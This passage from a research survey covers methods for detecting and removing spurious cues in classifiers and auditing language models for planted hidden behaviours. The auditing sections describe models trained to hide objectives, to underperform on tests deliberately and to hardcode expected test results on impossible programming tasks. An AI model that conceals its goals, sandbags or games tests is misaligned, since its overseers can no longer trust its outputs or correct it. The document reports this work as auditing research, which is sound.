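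Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. Signs of the model's strong general capabilities also led the company to hold a 24-hour alignment review before employees could use an early version widely. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risk remained low with existing safeguards. It described evaluation awareness and grader awareness as trends worth watching, though their effects on behaviour appeared modest.

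Internal evidence contributed to the alignment assessments of all three models, but it is not the deciding factor in any of these stated reasons. Its documented influence is clearer earlier, during training, when Anthropic sometimes corrected problems that feature monitoring had revealed.

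## Experiments with deliberately planted flaws

An audit that finds nothing may have missed a flaw, and even when an audit finds something, auditors often can't confirm what the model learned, as with many of Anthropic's readings of Claude's activations. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by planting a flaw. They train one model to rely on a cue they have chosen and another without this flaw, then apply the same debugging method to both. This shows whether the method misses the cue in the flawed model or falsely reports it in the normal one.

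Planting a flaw can fail, because a model trained with a tag on every image of one class may still learn the task from other features. Researchers therefore have to confirm by intervention that the flawed model depends on the planted cue and the normal model does not.

### Which bugs attribution maps reveal

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and looked for them with about 15 attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. They compared the resulting maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

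For the first bug, a spurious background, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers then compared each method's map with an ideal one that gave all the relevance to the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. In a second comparison, they weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the background without the animal, and the scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98. This standard is easier because it partly compares a method with itself. The two methods that had scored below 0.08 now scored highest.

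The maps were much less useful for the other bugs. When the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, the maps for a mislabelled image looked much like those from a model trained with the correct label (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99). They also reset the weights of a trained network to random values, starting with the last layer. The maps from several methods, including one version of LRP, barely changed, so they depended little on what the later layers had learned. Finally, they gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other kinds of image. The maps often looked so much like those from a network trained on clothing that a person could easily have missed the mismatch, although a numerical comparison showed that most methods ranked the pixels quite differently.

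In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model. With three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for the normal model, and 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the spurious background. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly (1, 2 and 1), but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. A Clever Hans model's predictions look right, so testers can judge it only by its maps. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background model did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model.

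### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

The researchers who checked those maps knew that the background was the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether such methods would help an engineer who didn't know the cue. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To plant a flaw, they gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty class.

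They confirmed each flaw with a spurious score. Let *j* be the class that had the cue in training, f(x) the model's prediction for an image without the cue, and x + c the same image with the cue added. Then

spurious score = P(f(x + c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j).

Suppose a model assigns 160 untagged X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag changes 144 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model flawed if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. They did not analyse models in between, such as one that combines a tag with some evidence from the bones.

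They then made three comparisons:

- **Known cue:** maps from the flawed model for images with the cue, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high score means that the method can confirm a suspicion.
- **Unknown cue:** maps from the flawed model and the normal model for images without the cue. A high score means that an engineer looking at such images would see nothing unusual.
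- **False alarm:** maps from the two models for images with the cue. A high score means that the normal model would look flawed as well.

The table gives SSIM scores for the hand X-rays. As a rough guide, the researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Known cue, tag | Known cue, blur | Unknown cue, tag | Unknown cue, blur | False alarm, tag | False alarm, blur |
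|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it works backward through the network. All four methods could confirm reliance on a visible tag. Across all three datasets, the known-cue scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag but only from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur, so the maps would have given little help to an engineer who correctly suspected the blur.

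The false alarms are serious enough that a map highlighting a tag is, on its own, weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. Normal models' maps for tagged images scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to the ideal map of the tag. For the dog photographs, gradient maps from normal models matched the ideal map slightly better than those from flawed models did (0.76 and 0.71).

The unknown-cue scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert an engineer to an unknown tag. But for three of the four methods, the scores were between 0.32 and 0.42 on all three datasets, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. The flawed and normal models therefore did produce different maps. An engineer would still struggle to use this difference, because there is usually no normal model to compare with, and a map of an untagged image cannot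 highlight the tag. Comparing two normal models trained from different random seeds would help show how much of the difference came from the cue.

The comparison also assumes that the engineer looks only at images without the cue. In practice, someone who examines training images from the affected class will come across tagged ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse classifier's source tag this way, without having suspected it.

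#### Concepts and influential training images

The researchers also tested TCAV. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were the planted cues and the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, such as the wrist and the finger joints. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those cues, but it did poorly on the blur. When they tested only the medical concepts, the scores for flawed and normal models did not differ significantly. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps.

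The third type of method ranks training images by their estimated influence on a prediction. Given a tagged test image, it ranked more tagged training images near the top for a flawed model than for a normal one. An engineer has to choose a tagged test image to see this difference.

A common quality check gave flawed models better scores. It measures how many of the most influential training images belong to the same class as the test image. A model that relies on the tag links tagged images to one another, and those images all have the same label in the training data. An engineer who used the check could therefore become more confident in the flawed model.

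#### The study of 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as in 2020. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
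|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no method led participants to reject the flawed model. With a warning, only participants who saw TCAV results rejected it. The explanations did make unwarned participants less sure of the flawed model. Their median rating for it was 4 when they saw only predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad or TCAV results, while the normal model's median stayed at 4.

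Only 51 of the participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Experienced engineers might do better, especially if they could run their own tests instead of judging a fixed set of results.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

Later the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reported that explanations can contain a lot of information about an unknown cue. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that receives an explanation of one prediction and decides whether it came from a flawed or a normal model. The explainer divergence score (EDS) is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from unseen models, and a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

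For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. This table gives the classifier's accuracy on two image datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes.

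| Images and cue | Attribution maps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

The theory behind the score comes from information theory. If the classifier were perfect, its average loss, measured in bits, would be

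loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the explanations of flawed and normal models. D is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In practice the classifiers were seldom good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

They also found a weakness in the similarity scores from the earlier study. They made artificial attribution maps for a stripe, some perfect and some pure noise. The unknown-cue score hardly distinguished them, at 0.991 for the perfect maps and 0.996 for the noise. Their own score was 82.3% for the perfect maps and 51.2% for the noise.

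The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps look different and whether people act on them. Cardozo and colleagues tested whether a program can extract the information from the maps, much as a probe tests what a layer encodes. They acknowledge that people often can't see this information.

The classifier learned from 140 models labelled as flawed or normal, and the flawed ones had the same cue as the models in the test. An engineer debugging a pneumonia detector could build such a collection only by already knowing which cue to plant. A harder test would be to train the classifier on models with squares and stripes, then measure how well it recognises models that rely on noise.

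It is also unclear what the classifier detected. If an image comes from an unaffected class and doesn't contain the cue, a perfect attribution map has no cue to highlight, and with the artificial maps the classifier could only guess (49.2%). With real maps from 3dshapes, it was at least 98.4% accurate on such images, so it must have used some other trace of the flawed training. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a spurious cue may change how a model processes unrelated classes. An engineer could use such a trace to detect that something is wrong, but not to identify the cue.

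### Coughs in emotional speech

Attribution worked better in an audio experiment where the cue was easy to locate. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, trained a network to classify recordings as happy, angry, sad or neutral. When they added a cough at a random point in every "happy" recording and retrained the network, its AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. A developer who didn't know about the coughs would have taken this for a large improvement.

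To locate the cue, the researchers divided each recording into segments of a tenth of a second and made about 3,000 copies, each with a different 20% to 40% of the segments silenced. They ran the copies through the network and fitted a simpler model to predict the network's score from which segments were silenced. A segment was important if knowing whether it was silenced helped to predict the score. The method found the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. It used only the network's inputs and outputs, not its activations.

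Bolaños and colleagues argue that these explanations would expose the problem even to a developer who did not know about it. This is plausible, because anyone who listened to the highlighted segments would hear coughing repeatedly, but the researchers didn't test it with listeners. The method would help less with a cue that runs through a whole recording, such as the background noise in the clinical speech collections.

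In one example, the network trained on the original recordings also gave some importance to an added cough, although it gave most to cheerful words such as "great". The researchers think the cough did affect the network's score, since the training data probably contained few coughs. Some of the false alarms in the X-ray experiments could have a similar cause. A model with a spurious score of 0.08 counts as normal, even though adding a tag changes 8% of the predictions that the score covers.

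### Auditing games for language models

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a language model and other groups try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave a language model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Marks and colleagues then trained the language model to conceal these biases.

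Three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). This is encouraging for human auditors, but four teams are too few to compare the tools they used, and the same people cannot repeat the game because they now know the answer. *AuditBench* also cites a later game in which auditors who could only chat with the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

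*Diff Mining* compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning. For the model from the game, it produced a list of words that included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that appears in another of the biases) and "AI". Engineers need a copy of the model from before fine-tuning to use the method. The list is easier to interpret for someone who knows the 52 biases than for an auditor who has to guess why "chocolate" is on it.

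#### AuditBench

To compare tools, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger form of further training to stop the models from admitting to the behaviour, which gives four models per behaviour.

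The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any of the guesses was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatically varied prompts | 58.0% |
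| Writing the user's next message, with automatically varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with automatically varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but the five that require it helped in some cases. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit for any type of model.

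Tools that use the model's internals helped in individual cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only one of 16 attempts by chatting with it. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw that features for AI governance and regulation were active, which led it to ask the model about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight attempts. But two of the tools that need no internal access succeeded in 15.

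Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to reach the right answer even when it had useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Tools could also distract the agent with false leads, which it followed. For example, models altered to be more honest often admitted to misconduct they had not learned.

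The researchers acknowledge that a more capable agent might have done better. The results therefore measure how well this agent used each tool, and a skilled engineer might get more from the same features. The success rate also doesn't penalise false alarms, since all 56 models are flawed and the agent may make nine wrong guesses. Adding normal models, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would show how often the agent reports a hidden behaviour that isn't there.

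### Sparse autoencoders and simple baselines

Researchers can also test sparse autoencoders on properties they have labelled in advance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 tasks in which a probe had to recover a property of a text from a language model's activations. For each task, they trained a probe on the autoencoder features, usually 16 or 128, that differed most between the two classes. They compared this probe with five standard methods that use the original activations, including logistic regression, a basic linear classifier.

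Researchers can make a weak method look good by trying many autoencoders and reporting the one that does best on the test data. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose methods as an engineer would, using separate validation data. For each task, they picked the best of the five standard methods, then the best from a larger set that also included the autoencoder probes. They then checked whether choosing from the larger set improved test results.

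With plenty of balanced data, the validation step selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoders did not help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did not beat logistic regression when some labels were wrong. The researchers had expected readable features to help most under these conditions.

The most relevant test for debugging used data that differed from the training data. On eight tasks, the researchers altered the test texts, for instance by switching to another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The autoencoder probes often performed worse than logistic regression. One probe had learned to recognise the phrase "living room" in English sentences. Its eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for scientific equipment, which has no obvious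 connection with the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024, and similar pruning on another task raised it by 0.052. In these cases the feature labels helped the researchers find and remove a spurious feature from the probe, although that feature came from the autoencoder itself.

Kantamneni and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for spurious correlations and other faults in the datasets. Simpler methods achieved much the same results, which had at first seemed promising. An ordinary probe is therefore a better starting point for an engineer who can name a cue and has labelled examples. The comparison provides less evidence about cues that nobody can name, which are the main reason for using a sparse autoencoder.

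A readable feature may not be useful for intervention either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders and found a rank correlation of only about 0.30 between how well a language model could interpret their features and how well those features could steer a model's output.

### How closely planted flaws resemble natural ones

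The planted cues in the image experiments were unusually simple. Each encoded a single class, which the flawed models nearly always predicted when the cue was present. Natural cues are often weaker and more widely spread. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, the hospital could be identified from most regions of the image, so an attribution map would have had no single place to highlight. The poor results for background blur are probably a better guide to such cues than the good results for the tag.

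The ideal maps also assume that a flawed model uses only the cue. A spurious score above 0.85 shows that the tag usually overrides other evidence, but the model may still use the bones alongside the tag or when there is no tag. An accurate map could then lose points for highlighting the bones.

Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours planted in language models may be too easy to find. They cite research in which narrow fine-tuning changed only a small, readable part of a model's representations. A fault that develops gradually throughout training might leave no such trace. On the other hand, they trained their models to hide the planted behaviour, whereas most models with natural faults, such as a pneumonia detector that relies on a hospital tag, have had no such training.

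The way researchers plant a flaw can affect the result as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned their behaviours from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but in 22.2% for models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On this harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model whose flaw arises naturally, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted flaw.

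Researchers who plant a flaw in a model still know only some of the flaws an audit could find. The original Llama model had quirks of its own, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove. If the agent reported one of these but missed the planted behaviour, the audit would count as a failure on the benchmark, even though the agent had found a real fault.

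## Experiments in removing a wrong cue

An engineer who suspects that a pneumonia model relies on a hospital tag can try to remove this reliance and retest the model. If the suspicion is right, accuracy should rise in the minority groups, where the tag points to the wrong label, and adding a tag to an X-ray should no longer change the prediction. Accuracy in the other groups may fall a little, because the tag helped there. In the worked example with 10,000 X-rays, replacing the tag-only model with the lungs-only model raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 93% but lowers the ordinary test score from 95% to 93%.

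Better accuracy in a minority group supports the diagnosis only if the repair changed little besides the model's use of the tag. Most repairs involve further training, which can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the tag. Suppose balancing the training data by tag and retraining the model raises accuracy in a minority group from 40% to 70%. If the same amount of retraining on data balanced by an irrelevant property raises it to 60%, only 10 of the 30 points depend on the tag.

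A failed repair doesn't rule out the suspected cue. The model may still contain another copy of the cue, as the network in the melanoma audit apparently did after losing 40 neurons, or it may not have learned anything better to use instead.

In April 2026, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender compared several kinds of repair in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The repairs change different things, so their success supports different conclusions about the original fault.

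### Group DRO

Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g is the average loss in group *g*. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on the 95% of images in the majority groups and 2.0 on the rest, for an average of 0.195. Another has a loss of 0.3 in every group. Standard training prefers the first model, because 0.195 is less than 0.3. Group DRO prefers the second, because its worst group has a loss of 0.3 instead of 2.0.

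In practice, the algorithm trains on all the groups and gives more weight to those with high recent losses. It needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, celebrity faces and pairs of sentences. In the sentence task, a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a spurious cue for contradiction. The table gives test accuracy for the worst group.

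| Training | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, full length | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, full length | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Standard, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

When trained to full length, Group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. The networks had memorised nearly all the training examples, so even the worst group had almost no loss left to reduce. Stopping training early prevented this memorisation. Standard training did much worse on the minority images when stopped early, so the gains from stopping Group DRO early depended on its focus on the worst group. Compared with full-length standard training, early-stopped Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 4.1 percentage points on Waterbirds, 3.0 on faces and 1.1 on sentence pairs.

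These results support the view that standard training had neglected the minority groups. They are weaker evidence of how the networks represented the cue, because Group DRO can change every weight.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed a much smaller change, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer, on a small dataset in which every group is the same size. In the two-number X-ray model, DFR could change the final score from 0.5*o* + 4*t* − 2 to something like 4*o* − 2 without altering *o* (the signs of disease) or *t* (the tag). This works only if the representation already contains signs of disease.

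To find out how often networks learn a useful feature alongside a spurious one, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds. When the background matched the bird in 95% of training images, the network reached 73.8% accuracy in the worst group. On test images with a plain grey background, it reached 93.7%. A network that had seen no minority examples in training improved even more, from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the other two could recognise the birds almost as well as if the backgrounds had never been misleading.

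These networks had already learned from ImageNet, which may have supplied the bird features. So the researchers also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit above a harder picture. When the digit always predicted the label in training, the networks' accuracy on the worst group was 0%. But a new linear classifier, trained on balanced data, could still use the representation to classify the lower picture with high accuracy when that picture was another digit or an item of clothing. For cars and trucks, the hardest pictures, it could do so reliably only when the digit had been an imperfect cue in training.

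The new classifier is a probe for the label, and DFR uses it as the model's last layer. When this fixes the model's errors on the minority groups, it is good evidence that the earlier layers contained the right information and that the original last layer gave it too little weight.

A failed last-layer repair is less informative than a successful one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important properties before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all the layers and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. An engineer whose last-layer repair fails should therefore check earlier layers before concluding that the model never learned the right property.

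### Removing or penalising a concept vector

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that repair a model using a concept vector for the suspected cue. The engineer computes the vector from images of a single class, for example tagged and untagged X-rays of diseased patients, so that it doesn't also encode the disease. One version of the vector is the average activation on tagged images minus the average on untagged ones. This version is less sensitive to noise than the weights of a linear classifier.

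Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the part of each activation *a* that lies along the vector *v*, scaled to length 1:

a′ = a − (a · v) v.

Suppose an image has the activation (3, 1) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). The calculation has three steps:

1. The dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.
2. The component along the vector is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08).
3. Subtracting it leaves (1.44, −1.08).

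The result has a dot product of zero with the concept vector. P-ClArC then adds back the average component of untagged images along that vector. If their average dot product with it is 1, P-ClArC adds (0.6, 0.8), which gives (2.04, −0.28). Every image now has the same value along the concept vector, the average for untagged images, so later layers can't use this direction to tell tagged images from untagged ones.

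The projection also weakens any other signal that lies partly along the tag's vector. Suppose the first number in the activation measures disease. Before the projection, one more unit of disease raises that number by 1. Afterwards, it raises the number by only 0.64, because part of the disease signal lay along the tag's vector. The method therefore works best when the disease and tag directions are at right angles, and the engineer has to choose a layer where they nearly are. The method also applies the same projection to all classes, even if the cue is legitimate evidence for one of them.

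Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone and trains the later layers to respond less to the cue. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = usual loss + λ (gradient · v)².

The term in brackets is the directional derivative that TCAV uses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier TCAV example, the derivative was 0.14, so the penalty would be 0.14²λ, or 0.0196λ. Engineers can apply the penalty to only some classes. If either method improves accuracy on the minority groups, that suggests the model used something along the vector, though the engineer still has to show that the vector represents only the tag.

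### Training on edited examples

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates the minority examples that the training data lack. It uses a generative model to change an image slightly until the classifier's prediction changes. The edited image is called a counterfactual. A teacher, usually a human expert, then judges whether the true label has changed too.

For example, a classifier that recognises blond hair may rely on gender because few men in its training data are blond. When the generative model edits a picture of a blond woman to change the prediction to "not blond", it may make the face look male and leave the hair unchanged. The teacher sees that the person is still blond, so CFKD adds the picture to the training data with the label "blond" and trains the classifier on it. If the edit had changed the hair instead, the classifier would have been using the right feature and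 would not need the picture. The teacher only has to recognise blond hair and does not need to know which cue the classifier uses.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, ran two controls. In the first, a teacher accepted or rejected edits at random, and the classifier ended up guessing, so the teacher's judgements mattered. In the second, adding random variations from the same generative model helped much less than CFKD. On an artificial task with coloured squares, the random variations raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 54.9%, while CFKD reached 94.5%.

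The method depends heavily on the program that makes the edits. On images of lymph-node tissue from the Camelyon17 collection, it raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% with the researchers' preferred program. Three other programs did not raise it, with scores of 55.3%, 48.4% and 50.8%. The gains were smaller for classifiers built on UNI, a general model for tissue images. A linear classifier on UNI's representation improved from 70.6% to 75.2%, and a fine-tuned version from 67.9% to 70.6%.

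CFKD still helped when the suspected cue had no correlation with the label in the training data. Bender and colleagues conclude that some of the gain must come from correcting other, unknown cues. It could also come from the teacher's general knowledge of the task. Either way, an improvement after CFKD doesn't identify the cue that caused the original errors. The edited images are better evidence, because an engineer can see whether the edits changed the hair or the face.

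### Comparing the repairs with little data

Earlier tests of Group DRO and DFR often had hundreds of minority examples. Delzer and Bender tested how well repairs work when such examples are scarce, as they often are in medicine. They used five image collections, each with two classes and one known cue.

| Collection | Task | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
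| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is an ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

For each of the first four, they made two datasets of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the groups had 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, so the cue matched the label 98% of the time. In the asymmetric version, they had 250, 250, 490 and 10, so the cue was informative but only one group was small. They split each dataset into 800 training and 200 validation images, which left 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group. The follicle dataset had a natural correlation between size and stage. Its 1,507 images showed 776 small and 155 large early-stage follicles, and 117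 small and 459 large growing ones.

They trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on each dataset and applied every repair to that network. Before any repair, the network trained on symmetric Squares was 97.5% accurate on its validation images. On a test set with groups of equal size, its accuracy was 51.1% overall and 1.8% in the worst group.

The next table shows average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. All the repairs except CFKD received the true group labels.

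| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
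| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD had the highest score on six of the nine datasets. On symmetric Squares, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%. But unlike the other methods, it had help from a teacher network that had learned the same task from balanced data and stood in for a human expert. Both researchers also co-wrote the 2025 CFKD paper, and most of that paper's scores are identical to those in this comparison for the symmetric datasets and Follicles, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

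The test put DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on new images, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. Except on Follicles, DFR had 32 images, and the networks usually classified nearly all of them correctly already, which left little error to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the initial accuracy on them was 81.6%, it came second. Its poor results elsewhere therefore don't show that the representations lacked the right features. Group DRO probably also had too little error to learn from, because the researchers applied it to trained networks instead of using it from the start.

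Each dataset had only one original network, and the Follicles test set had only about 150 images, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

#### Group labels from SpRAy

Engineers rarely know which images contain an unsuspected cue. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with group labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they plotted the maps and marked the clusters by hand. This produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets.

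SpRAy's labels were almost perfect on Squares. On symmetric Smiling, it put 30 images in a minority group that actually had 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. On Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender, and on Camelyon17 it picked out a black bar that covered part of some images. Background colour and the black bar may be real cues, but they were not the ones the researchers were trying to remove.

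Four repairs needed group labels, which gave 20 comparisons between true labels and SpRAy's across the five datasets. Average group accuracy was lower with SpRAy's labels in 14 of them, higher in 5 and the same in 1. On Follicles, RR-ClArC lost the most, falling from 79.8% with true labels to 68.8% with SpRAy's, which was below the unrepaired network's score. Some of the differences must be noise, because RR-ClArC scored 7.2 percentage points higher with SpRAy's labels on symmetric Squares, where the two sets of labels were nearly identical.

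#### Choosing between repaired models

Most repairs have settings, such as the layer or the strength of a penalty. Delzer and Bender tried many combinations and kept the network with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a minority group has two validation images, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

If a network is right half the time in both minority groups and its errors are independent, it has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four validation images from those groups correctly. Among 200 such networks, about 12 would have perfect minority scores by chance. The more settings an engineer tries, the more likely they are to select one of these networks.

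This happened when the researchers repaired the symmetric Smiling network with RR-ClArC and SpRAy's labels. They used the validation images to choose a network, which scored 57.0% on the test set. Another of the 20 highest-ranked networks would have come close to the 68.7% they had reached with true labels. The repair had worked, but they had no reliable way to recognise the better network. On Follicles, which had more minority images, the P-ClArC network they chose scored 76.6%, while one that differed only in how they had computed the concept vector scored 81.1%. Group DRO was less exposed to this problem because it had fewer settings to try.

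### Removing the cue from the training data

A repair to one model doesn't protect the next model that developers train on the same data. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, published in October, tried to remove the cue from the images themselves. Their method, DictXAI, describes each image as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary. An example dictionary for handwritten digits has 800 patterns, mostly pieces of pen strokes. For an image *x* and patterns d_j, the method finds weights α_j that minimise

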